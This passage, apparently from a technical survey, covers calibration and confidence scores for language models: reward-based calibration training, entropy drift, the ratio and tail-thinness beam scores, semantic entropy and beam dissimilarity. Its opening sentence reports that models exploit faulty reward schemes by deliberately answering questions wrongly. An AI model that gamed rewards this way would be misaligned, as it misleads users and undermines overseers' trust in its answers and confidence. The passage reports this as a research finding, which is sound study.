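Tan and colleagues prove which schemes avoid the problem in general, and report that models trained on practical datasets exploit faulty schemes by deliberately answering some questions wrongly. They also construct safe schemes that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. A hospital might prefer a model that errs towards underconfidence, because unnecessary checks do less harm than missed errors.

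Training with a sound reward can still leave a model poorly calibrated. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training the post-trained Qwen3 14B on trivia questions with a reward for correctness plus a Brier term. Over 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised training from the same starting point, on target confidences derived from the model's internal activations, reduced the ECE to 0.031. The researchers had tuned the reinforcement learning only lightly, so a more careful attempt might succeed.

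*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* offers a possible explanation. Stated confidence tends to collapse to a few values, and because the model samples it as text, the calibration error can influence training only through the overall reward. The paper's method, CREDO, reads confidence from the network in a form that training can adjust directly. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on maths and code tasks.

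Other methods change what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that forcing confidence to match correctness exactly can interfere with learning to reason. Its method rewards the model for giving higher confidence to partial solutions that are more likely to succeed, which trains ranking more directly than calibration. These methods train a separate confidence estimate, so even if they succeed, the output token probabilities may still be miscalibrated.

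### Drift in long texts

The good results for base models come from answers of a sentence or less. For texts of hundreds of tokens, which are rarely right or wrong as a whole, researchers have instead compared the model's entropy per token on text it generates with its log loss per token on text people wrote. The two would be equal if the model reproduced human writing perfectly. Generated text tends to be incoherent when the entropy is above the log loss and repetitive when it is below. The comparison doesn't measure truth, so a model whose entropy matches its log loss could still write falsehoods.

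Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that entropy rises as the generated text gets longer. They expressed entropy as an effective number of choices for the next word, which for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own text.

Small errors at each step can add up because the model continues from its own output, whereas in training it always continued from human text. Let ε be the model's average excess loss per token over a perfect model, M the vocabulary size and T the length of the text. Braverman and colleagues proved that, after a slight smoothing of the model's distribution, the gap between entropy and log loss per token is at most

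√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε) / T).

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an ε of 0.001 and a text of 500 tokens, the limit is about 10.8. That is also the highest entropy possible with a vocabulary of this size, so the bound guarantees nothing even for a very accurate model.

Making models larger has not solved the problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models from four open-weight families continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models on the articles and stories, but the larger models did moderately better on code.

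Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how common rare words are. In their simplified account, a model goes wrong when it generates a token it saw only once in training. If a token's frequency falls with its rank r as 1/r^α, the chance of generating such a token falls with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1). They measured an α of about 1.5 for code, so ten times as much data would reduce that chance by 54%. For the stories, α was 1.11, so the reduction would be only about 20%. In their experiments, the error on articles and stories shrank so slowly with size that cutting it to a tenth could take about ten billion times as much data.

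Post-training hides the drift in entropy because, like a lower temperature, it reduces the entropy of generated text. This helps to explain how chatbots write long, coherent replies. Cao and colleagues found that post-training also raised the log loss on human text and made the entropy too low in the largest models. Post-training can therefore leave a model with too narrow a distribution for long texts as well as for short answers.

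They also proved that a model's entropy could in principle match its log loss without this drawback, if one could predict the entropy that would follow each candidate token. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token and position. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) made a related idea usable by estimating the entropy of the continuation for only a few candidates at each step. Model judges rated the resulting stories and summaries higher than those from top-k and top-p sampling, and accuracy on GSM8K was also higher.

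## Scores from the shape of the distribution, the ratio and tail-thinness methods

Even a perfectly calibrated model must divide its probability among all the good outputs, so better training alone cannot make the probability of one output a reliable sign of quality. Flores and colleagues compare the probabilities of many candidates instead. Their two scores, the ratio and tail thinness, are high when a few candidates have much more probability than the rest. Both ranked outputs well in several tests of translation and question answering. They did badly on news summaries, and in a follow-up, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the ratio was near or below chance on four larger models.

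### A steep slope and a thin tail

Flores and colleagues proposed two features of the distribution that should accompany good outputs, however many good outputs there are. The first is a steep slope, where the best candidates are much more probable than an average one. The second is a thin tail, where many bad candidates each have very little probability. The researchers expect the candidates to have similar probabilities when the model has found nothing good.

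This is a hypothesis about how models behave, and it can't hold for every input. In the earlier example, a translation with ten places where two choices are equally good has 1,024 equivalent versions. The hundred most probable candidates would all be good and equally probable. Both scores would be at their lowest possible value because that distribution is flat.

### From beam search to a score

Both methods start with a beam search that returns N = 100 candidates. Let p_1 be the sequence probability of the most probable candidate, p_2 that of the next, and so on down to p_100. The ratio score is

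Ratio = p_1 / p_k,

where the k-th candidate stands for an average one. The ratio is 1 if the first k candidates are equally probable, and it has no upper limit. Flores and colleagues expected the best k to differ between tasks, so they tuned it on validation data.

Tail thinness uses all the candidates:

Tail thinness = q_1² + q_2² + … + q_N².

Here q_1 to q_N are the candidates' probabilities, normalised to add up to 1. Tail thinness is 1 if one candidate has all the probability, and 1/N, or 0.01, if all hundred are equally likely. The formula adapts a measure that Hening Huang proposed in 2024 for statistical distributions. Ecologists and economists have long used the same sum to measure how far a few species dominate a habitat or a few firms dominate a market. The sum is also the probability that two candidates drawn independently from q are the same. Tail thinness is therefore similar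 to a measure of agreement among samples, except that two candidates agree only if they match token for token.

Normalisation is necessary because the hundred candidates almost never have all the probability between them. Flores and colleagues use a softmax with a temperature T, but their paper is unclear about what goes into it. The main text refers to the sequence probabilities. An appendix defines the input as a sum over tokens, which makes sense only for logarithms of probabilities. With logarithms, the result is

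q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all candidates j),

and at T = 1 this simply divides each probability by the total. If the softmax took the probabilities themselves, its inputs would all lie between 0 and 1, and at T = 1 it would make the hundred candidates almost equal. Tail thinness could then only range from 0.0100 to 0.0103. It could still rank outputs, but the ranking would depend on how large the raw probabilities are as well as on their shape. The calculations below use logarithms and T = 1 unless they give another temperature.

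### Four distributions over a hundred candidates

Suppose the probabilities of the hundred candidates sum to 1. In case A, one candidate has 0.90 and the other 99 share 0.10 equally. In case B, three right answers have 0.30 each and the other 97 candidates share 0.10. In case C, every candidate has 0.01. Case D has the same probabilities as B, but two of the three leading answers are wrong.

| Case | Top probability | Tail thinness | 1 / tail thinness | Ratio, k = 2 | Ratio, k = 10 |
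|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.810 | 1.2 | 891 | 891 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.270 | 3.7 | 1 | 291 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.270 | 3.7 | 1 | 291 |

Tail thinness falls from 0.81 to 0.27 between A and B, although the model has found more right answers in B. If m equally probable right answers share a probability of 0.90, tail thinness is roughly 0.81/m, as long as m is small. The inverse of tail thinness is an effective number of candidates, since it is about 1 when one candidate dominates and exactly m when m candidates share all the probability equally. A score that counts candidates in this way must fall when the number of right answers rises, as agreement among samples did in the MACE benchmark.

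The advantage over the top probability is therefore only partial. It appears with a fifth distribution, in which one candidate has 0.45 and the other 99 share 0.55. The top probability ranks this distribution above B, by 0.45 to 0.30, but tail thinness ranks B higher, by 0.270 to 0.206, and so does the ratio at k = 10, by 291 to 81. The ratio keeps this advantage with more right answers than tail thinness does. If B had six right answers at 0.15 each instead of three at 0.30, its tail thinness would be only 0.135, below the fifth distribution's, but its ratio would be 141, still above.

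This tolerance depends on k, which must be larger than the number of right answers. At k = 2 or k = 3, the ratio in case B is between two right answers and equals 1, the same as for the flat distribution in C. Choosing k therefore means guessing how many good outputs a typical input has. A single value of k can't suit a dataset in which some questions have one right answer and others have twenty.

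Cases B and D consist of the same hundred numbers, so any score that uses only those numbers is the same for both. Suppose a museum opens at ten. The leading candidates might be "From ten.", "At ten." and "It opens at ten." in case B, and "At nine.", "At ten." and "At eleven." in case D. A random pick from the three is right every time in B and a third of the time in D. Telling the cases apart requires looking at what the candidates mean. These scores also can't show whether the leading candidate in case A is true, since a model that gives 0.90 to a falsehood still gets the highest scores in the table.

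Whether shape is a useful guide therefore depends on how often a model's leading candidates are right, which varies with the model and the task. Flores and colleagues show three examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, where both of their scores were high and the outputs were right. Two of the questions had several valid answers, and on those the average log-probability of the tokens was low. But they had searched for cases where their scores were high and other scores were low, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show how common such cases are.

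### The effect of output length

Comparing candidates removes part of the penalty on long outputs. If the best candidate and the k-th best are both 50 tokens long, the probabilities of the tokens they share in the same context cancel in the ratio. But length still affects the shape of the distribution, because a longer text has more places where a small change produces another good candidate.

The ratio and tail thinness both depend on how many uncertain words a text has, even when the probabilities at each one are the same. If a text has n places where the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and every other token is certain, then switching one word to the less likely option makes a candidate nine times less probable. With n = 5, only five candidates differ from the best one by a single word, so the tenth-best differs by two and the ratio at k = 10 is 81. With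 n = 50, fifty candidates differ by a single word, so the ratio at k = 10 is 9. Tail thinness over the best hundred candidates (there are only 32 when n = 5) falls from 0.37 with n = 5 to 0.03 with n = 50.

A reviewer who checked the lowest-scored outputs first would therefore see many long ones. Long texts contain more errors on some tasks, so this may be partly justified. But the effect of length complicates the experiments, because Flores and colleagues measure quality with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which also depend on length, and include no baseline that uses length alone.

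### Results for BART and Flan-T5

Flores and colleagues fine-tuned BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, two open-weight models with far fewer than a billion parameters. They trained each model separately on nine datasets, in most cases for only a few hundred steps. Three datasets pair English with Filipino, German or Russian translations. SQuAD and HotpotQA contain questions with short answers. The other four contain texts to summarise, which are debate arguments, Reddit posts and news articles (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail).

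For about 1,000 test inputs per dataset, they measured the quality of the best beam-search candidate with BLEU for translations, F1 for answers and ROUGE-L for summaries. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these values and each confidence score.

The comparison included seven earlier scores. Two, the average entropy and the average log-probability of the tokens, use the probabilities from a single run. The second ranks outputs exactly as the length-normalised probability does. A third score is a weighted average of the length-normalised log-probabilities of the ten best candidates. The remaining four rely on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that repeated runs give different results. One averages the entropy over ten such runs. The other three measure how similar the ten outputs are, using BLEU, the related metric METEOR, or the token probabilities.

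With BART, the better of the two new scores had the highest correlation on six of the nine datasets. With Flan-T5, it did so on four. Tail thinness had eight of these ten leads and the ratio had two. Some of the strongest and weakest results were:

| Dataset and model | Best earlier score | Ratio | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English, BART | 0.602 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| German–English, BART | 0.512 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
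| SQuAD, BART | 0.394 | 0.505 | 0.493 |
| HotpotQA, Flan-T5 | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.451 |
| German–English, Flan-T5 | 0.462 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, BART | 0.295 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-T5 | 0.380 | 0.055 | 0.031 |

Six of the ten leads were statistically significant at the 5% level. In the other four, the margin was between 0.005 and 0.029, too small to matter much in practice. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because it uses the best earlier score in each row, and a user would not know in advance which score that is. On the German–English data with BART, for example, the average log-probability had a correlation of only 0.028.

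The benefit depended heavily on the model. With BART, tail thinness had an average correlation of 0.46 across the nine datasets, compared with 0.32 for the best earlier score. With Flan-T5, tail thinness and the METEOR score both averaged 0.33. The contrast was clearest on the German–English data, where tail thinness had a correlation of 0.648 with BART but 0.190 with Flan-T5. Flores and colleagues do not explain this difference.

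The table also gives only absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a correlation was positive or negative. This is harmless for entropy, which is expected to be high when quality is low. For the ratio and tail thinness, a negative correlation would mean that outputs with higher confidence tended to be worse. The strong results are probably positive, since the validation data would have revealed a reversed score, but a value such as 0.190 is harder to interpret without its sign.

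### Choosing k and the temperature

The paper lists the values of k and T for each dataset and model. Some listed values of k are 1, which would make every ratio equal to 1, so the paper apparently numbers candidates from zero. The table below adds one to each k, so that 2 refers to the second-best candidate.

| Dataset | k, BART | k, Flan-T5 | T, BART | T, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
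| German | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Russian | 80 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| SQuAD | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Debate arguments | 96 | 86 | 1 | 1 |
| Reddit | 3 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 4 | 78 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| XSum | 5 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Translation needed a large k and question answering a small one. Flores and colleagues suggest that k marks the boundary between good and average candidates, which comes later in the list when a task allows many good outputs. This explanation fits the four cases above. A short answer taken from a passage may have only one acceptable form, so the second-best candidate is already a competing answer. A sentence may have dozens of acceptable translations, so only a candidate far down the list is clearly worse.

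The summarization results fit this account less well. For three of the four summary datasets, the chosen k was between 3 and 5 with BART and between 78 and 100 with Flan-T5, although the number of good summaries of an article doesn't depend on the model. The difference may be due to chance, because the validation sets had only about 100 examples each. A Spearman correlation from 100 examples has a standard error of about 0.1, so a wide range of k could have looked equally good.

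Flores and colleagues also suggest that the best k for summaries might exceed 100, the largest value they had the resources to compute, and that this limit hurt their scores' performance. This is plausible for Flan-T5 on XSum, where k was 99, but it does not explain the low correlations for BART on the two news datasets, where the best k was 4 or 5 and larger values were available.

The temperatures follow a similar pattern for questions and translations. At T = 0.05, the normalisation raises each probability to the power of 20, so a candidate that is 10% more probable than the runner-up gets 6.7 times the runner-up's weight. Tail thinness then mostly measures how far the best candidate leads the second-best, much as the ratio does at k = 2. Both settings were chosen for short answers, where the runner-up is often a different answer.

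The lowest temperatures make more sense if the softmax takes probabilities rather than logarithms. With logarithms, T = 0.001 raises each probability to the power 1,000, so a 1% lead becomes a factor of about 21,000 and tail thinness is close to 1 for almost every output. However, T = 1 makes more sense for long translations if the softmax takes logarithms. Both versions are therefore worth testing on one's own validation data.

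Tuning also requires labelled data. A hundred inputs with reference outputs is a small set for machine learning, but a hospital that translates into a rare language might have none. The earlier scores in the comparison had no settings tuned this way, which gave the new ones a slight advantage.

### Confident mistranslations and mislabelled summaries

Flores and colleagues examined outputs on which confidence and measured quality disagreed, including wrong translations with high confidence scores. In one English sentence, a visitor to archipelagos and lakes does not necessarily need a yacht. Flan-T5's Filipino version means "Archipelagos and land do not need a yacht", with the word for land replacing the word for lakes. In another example, a bus that travels regularly to Sintra and stops at Cabo da Roca is mistranslated as starting from both places.

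These sentences are fluent, but one or two decisive words are wrong. A model that doesn't know the Filipino for "lakes" can still give much more probability to a few candidates that all contain the same mistake than to the rest. A steep distribution shows that the model strongly prefers some outputs, but those outputs can be wrong.

Other disagreements came from the quality metric. One summary of a football article conveyed the main point, that Ashley Young had mocked Manchester City's fans after his team's win, but got a low ROUGE-L score because the reference used different wording and mentioned other details. In a second case, the reference was a poor summary of a travel article. A third summary listed the same seized animals twice in nearly identical sentences but still got a high ROUGE-L score because the reference also contains that sentence.

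A poor metric would lower the correlations of even good confidence scores, so it may explain some of the weak results on news. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because the dropout scores were evaluated against the same ROUGE-L labels on CNN/Daily Mail and reached correlations of 0.295 and 0.380, several times those of tail thinness. Unless the dropout scores share a bias with ROUGE-L, they must contain information about the summaries that the shape of the distribution lacks.

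### Ranking measured, calibration untested

Flores and colleagues measured only ranking, so their results do not show that either score can be read as a probability. A ratio of 291 cannot be a probability of being right. Tail thinness is not one either, although it lies between 0.01 and 1. In case B, tail thinness is 0.27, yet any of the three leading answers is certain to be right.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also uses the word "calibration" for the PRR, which measures ranking. In one experiment, it rescales the scores so that the lowest in the test set becomes 0% and the highest 100%, to show users an estimated chance that the answer is right. Rescaling puts the scores in the right range but doesn't make them estimates of that chance. If the outputs with the lowest scores were right half the time, users would still see a figure close to 0%.

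### Tail thinness and beam entropy

Beam entropy is an older way to summarise how widely the candidates' probabilities spread. With the same normalised probabilities, it is

Beam entropy = −(q_1 × ln q_1 + q_2 × ln q_2 + … + q_N × ln q_N).

Low values mean that a few candidates have most of the probability. The values for cases A, B and C are 0.78, 1.77 and 4.61, which is the same order as tail thinness gives.

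The two measures performed almost identically. Flores and colleagues found correlations within 0.003 of each other in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and model. For Russian–English with BART, both were 0.779. Tail thinness did slightly better on SQuAD (0.582 against 0.565 for Flan-T5), and entropy did better for Flan-T5 on Reddit posts (0.346 against 0.300). The gains over earlier scores thus come from using the distribution over a hundred candidates, and the choice between these two formulas makes little difference.

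Tail thinness depends mainly on the few most probable candidates, and the tail affects it only by taking probability away from them. Flores and colleagues prefer it because they consider it a better description of the tail, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. In case A, the 99 improbable candidates contribute 0.69 to the entropy of 0.78 but only 0.0001 to the tail thinness of 0.8101, because squaring makes small numbers negligible. The sum of squares always lies between the top normalised probability and the square of that probability, so a user could approximate the score with a single division. Neither Flores and colleagues nor *Confident in a Confidence Score* tests that simpler score, so it is unclear how much of the benefit it would keep.

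### Normalised shape against total probability

Normalisation discards the total probability of the candidates, and the ratio cancels it. Suppose every candidate in case A were a thousand times less probable, so that the best had 0.0009 and the other 99 shared 0.0001. The ratio and tail thinness would not change, but the list would cover only 0.1% of the probability of everything the model might write, instead of all of it, and nobody would know what the remaining 99.9% contains.

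For a long translation, a tiny total is normal and says little about quality, so discarding it is helpful. For a one-word answer, it would mean that the model has spread its probability over a very large number of other answers, which a reviewer would want to know. The obvious way to keep this information is to add up the raw sequence probabilities of the candidates:

Total = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N.

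The total is 1 in all four cases above, so it doesn't penalise B for having three right answers, but it also can't distinguish A or B from the flat distribution in C. Shape and total therefore fail in different ways. The aggregation score that Wang and colleagues tested on MACE relies on raw probabilities for the same reason.

Even for short answers, a beam search often leaves out much of the probability. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the ten best candidates from Gemma 3 4B had more than 84.2% of it on only 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions, and on 30–40% of those with answers of up to three tokens. Above 84.2%, their theorem guarantees that ten beams estimate the disagreement among a model's answers more accurately than ten samples. They also found that adding a small constant to the candidates' total probability before dividing by it can stabilise the weights when that total is small.

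Flores and colleagues compared their scores with a sum over the top candidates. Tail thinness had the higher correlation in 12 of the 18 combinations, often by a wide margin:

| Dataset and model | Tail thinness | Sum of candidate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| German–English, BART | 0.648 | 0.165 |
| Russian–English, Flan-T5 | 0.506 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5 | 0.582 | 0.006 |
| Filipino–English, Flan-T5 | 0.380 | 0.495 |
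| Reddit, Flan-T5 | 0.300 | 0.575 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-T5 | 0.031 | 0.162 |

These results favour shape for answers and total probability for some of the summaries, but the sum may not have been calculated as in the formula. In all 14 combinations for translation and summarisation, the sum's correlation was within 0.003 of that of the weighted average of length-normalised log-probabilities. The two should behave differently, because raw sequence probabilities fall steeply with length and length-normalised ones do not. The close match suggests that the sum also used length-normalised probabilities, and beam-search software commonly returns scores in that form. If so, the experiment did not test total probability, and the comparison remains open.

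A user could also keep both kinds of information by summing the squares of the raw probabilities without normalising them. The result equals tail thinness multiplied by the square of the total probability. It is the chance that two independent runs of the model return the same candidate from the list. This score would fall sharply as outputs get longer, so it would suit short answers better than translations.

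### Computation and newer models

For a discharge note of 500 tokens, a search with 100 beams requires computing next-token distributions for about 50,000 tokens instead of 500, although the hardware can process many of them at once. Flores and colleagues used roughly 80 hours on one graphics processor to train and run their two small models, and they name computation as a main limitation. Where a small k works, the method needs much less computation, since the ratio at k = 2 requires only two candidates.

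*Confident in a Confidence Score* tested the ratio, a sum over beam candidates and ten other scores on newer models. Its code is in the same GitHub account as the original paper's, so it isn't an independent replication. It fine-tuned BART, Flan-T5 and four larger open-weight models on English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD and school-level maths problems. It did not test tail thinness, and the main evidence for that method still comes from BART and Flan-T5.

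The clearest results come from a separate experiment on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions. A model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided which answers were right, so word overlap played no part. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Ratio, before or early in fine-tuning | Ratio, after | Sum over candidates, after | Average token log-probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.542 | 0.639 |
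| Flan-T5 | 0.609 | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.618 | 0.507 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.508 | 0.465 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.443 | 0.482 | 0.480 | 0.517 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.553 |

After fine-tuning, the ratio worked best on Flan-T5, one of the two models it was designed for. On the four larger models it scored between 0.409 and 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. The sum and the average log-probability did barely better on those models, so the ratio alone does not explain the poor results.

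TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test for any score based on probabilities, because a model can easily assign most of the probability to a popular falsehood. The test set had fewer than the dataset's 817 questions, because the researchers removed some and used others for training, so chance could account for differences of several hundredths. The results are a good reason not to assume that the ratio works on a larger model, but they do not show that it would fail on translation, where it originally did best.

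The paper's main finding is that fine-tuning changes the ranking ability of confidence scores unpredictably, worsening it in 112 of 216 comparisons and improving it in 104. This near-even split is partly an artefact, because high values of some scores, such as entropy, indicate low confidence, and the comparison did not reverse their sign. When BART was fine-tuned on SQuAD, the PRR of the average token log-probability rose by 0.626 and that of the average entropy fell by 0.638. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the paper counts the first as a gain and the second as a loss.

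The results for single scores avoid this problem, and they show large changes. When Qwen 2.5 14B was trained to translate into Afrikaans, the ratio ranked outputs well in the first epochs (passes through the training data), but the sum over candidates did better later. Averaged over three training runs, the ratio's PRR fell by as much as 0.279 from one epoch to the next. A developer who chose the ratio after one epoch and then kept training could end up with a much worse score without noticing.

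One cause is that fine-tuning raises probabilities whether or not the outputs improve. For BART on SQuAD, the average log-probability rose without a gain in quality in 45.5% of the comparisons between successive epochs, and both rose in only 9.5%. Outputs that resembled the training examples also tended to have slightly higher confidence on SQuAD and the maths problems. In one TruthfulQA example, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a rescaled confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to retest its confidence scores, and to retune k if the score is a ratio.

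## Grouping candidate answers by meaning

Tail thinness and the ratio use only the candidates' probabilities, so they cannot distinguish three wordings of one answer from three conflicting answers. Grouping the candidates by meaning first fixes this, but the resulting scores still depend on whether the model's answers agree, so a mistake the model repeats on every run can still receive a high confidence score.

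### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind. The method first samples several answers to the same question, usually about ten. It then sorts them into semantic classes, putting two answers in the same class if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these two answers go in different classes.

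A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes each comparison. It processes every answer together with the question, since the word "Paris" alone is not a claim. A new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing class. Kuhn and colleagues checked the groupings against 300 hand-made labels and found them 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

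The software then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each class and divides by the total over all classes. If P(k) is the resulting share of class k, the semantic entropy is

SE = −(sum of P(k) × ln P(k) over all classes k).

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings, so a high value indicates low confidence. If the probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each class can serve as P(k), which gives "discrete" semantic entropy.

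For example, suppose ten samples in reply to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" are:

| Answer | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 3 |
| It was Mary Shelley | 2 |
| Mary Shelley wrote it | 2 |
| The author is Mary Shelley | 1 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 1 |
| Percy Shelley | 1 |

The entropy over the six wordings is 1.70, and the highest possible value for ten samples is 2.30. The first five wordings name the same author, so there are two classes, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The semantic entropy is therefore 0.33. If the six wordings had named six different authors, both entropies would be 1.70.

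Papers do not all use the same formula. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each class by its probability, as in the formula above. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln P(k) over the classes with equal weight, which makes rare meanings count for more and gives 1.20 instead of 0.33 for the samples above. Values from the two versions are not comparable.

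### The original results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open-weight base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, its AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the classes, or groups of answers with the same meaning, did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into 3.89 classes on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3, a rule that can mark correct answers wrong when they are written as full sentences.

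The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, covered six post-trained open-weight models and five datasets, with answers about a sentence long. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

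Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to paragraphs. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the texts into 150 factual claims. They tested individual claims rather than resampling whole biographies because one version might describe the person's family and the next their career. For each claim, a model generated questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over a claim's questions predicted which claims were false better than P(True) or asking the model directly. The method requires many extra model runs for every paragraph.

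### Results on newer models

Later evaluations gave less uniform results. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had average AUROCs of 0.826 on TriviaQA, 0.760 on biomedical questions and 0.702 on medical ones, compared with 0.646, 0.662 and 0.622 for sequence probability. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) repeated the earlier tests on Falcon 7B, one of the models from the *Nature* study, and found AUROCs from 0.665 to 0.831 across five datasets. The discrete version, which counts samples instead of using the model's probabilities, came within 0.013 on each dataset, so people who can't see those probabilities lose little by using it.

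Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, reached a different result with small Qwen3 models. These are their AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Sequence probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.676 | 0.650 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.753 |

Semantic entropy, which uses a set of samples, did slightly better than a single probability on the smaller model and much worse on the larger one. With Qwen3 4B, it was also close to chance on maths problems answered without written reasoning (0.511) and on programming tasks (0.471). A likely reason for the programming result is that a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may not recognise when two different-looking programs do the same thing.

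The two methods with the best overall rank in that study measure how similar each pair of samples is on a continuous scale, rather than sorting answers into classes. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision that can go wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service was launched and answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. Because the year does not imply the full date, the samples formed two classes and the model looked uncertain, although the difference hardly mattered.

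Sampling seems to help with longer answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that answer questions about images. On long, open-ended answers, methods that compare the meanings of samples had the highest AUROCs, well above those of scores based on token probabilities. With ten samples, these methods required about 11 times the computation of a single answer.

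### Doubt about a question and confidence in an answer

Semantic entropy has one value per question, whichever answer the user sees. In the *Frankenstein* example, it is 0.33 whether the system displays "Mary Shelley" or "Percy Shelley". A reviewer would want a low confidence score for "Percy Shelley", since nine out of ten samples contradict it.

The dissimilarity score measures confidence in one particular answer. Let y* be the answer on display, and let s(y, y*) be the similarity in meaning between it and another output y, from 0 to 1. The dissimilarity is the expected value of 1 − s when y comes from the model's own distribution:

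D(y*) = E[1 − s(y, y*)].

Researchers usually estimate the dissimilarity D by drawing M samples and averaging 1 − s over them, where s is the similarity between a sample and the displayed answer. If s is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, 1 − D is the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, and D is 0.1 for "Mary Shelley" and 0.9 for "Percy Shelley". In practice, s is often the probability that an entailment model gives to "entailment", so partial agreement counts too.

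A related score, CoCoA, multiplies the dissimilarity by an uncertainty measure based on the answer's own probability, such as −ln p(y*). *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that this keeps information that semantic entropy discards about the most likely output.

### Replacing samples with beams

Fadeeva and colleagues argue that sampling is an inefficient way to estimate dissimilarity for short answers. On TriviaQA, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when the answer had two to four tokens, and about 17% did so at eight tokens or more. Repeats help estimate an answer's probability when the probabilities are hidden, but if software can read the sequence probability directly, a repeat takes another run and adds no information. The estimate also changes from one set of samples to the next.

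Their alternative takes M distinct candidates b_1 to b_M from beam search and weights each by its probability:

w_i = p(b_i) / (p(b_1) + … + p(b_M)),

D_beam(y*) = sum of w_i × (1 − s(b_i, y*)) over all M candidates.

In the museum example from the first section, a search with three beams returns "From ten." at 0.324, "At nine." at 0.180 and "At ten." at 0.158, for a total of 0.662. Greedy decoding returns "At nine.", which has a dissimilarity of (0.324 + 0.158)/0.662, or about 0.73, because the two candidates that contradict it have most of the weight. The dissimilarity of "From ten." is 0.27. Without weights, an improbable candidate would count as much as the most probable one.

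The weights are the same normalised probabilities that tail thinness uses. If s were 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, the average of 1 − D_beam over the candidates, weighted by w_i, would equal the tail thinness. Dissimilarity differs from tail thinness in that it accounts for similarity in meaning and scores one answer rather than the whole list.

### When beams are more accurate than samples

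Beams leave out part of the distribution, which biases the estimate, while samples add random error. Let m be the total probability of the beams, d_in the average dissimilarity between the beams and the displayed answer, and d_out the average dissimilarity for all other outputs. The true value is m × d_in + (1 − m) × d_out, but the beams give only d_in. The error is therefore (1 − m) × |d_in − d_out|. The typical error of M samples is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of 1 − s over the model's outputs. Beams are more accurate when

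(1 − m) × |d_in − d_out| < σ/√M.

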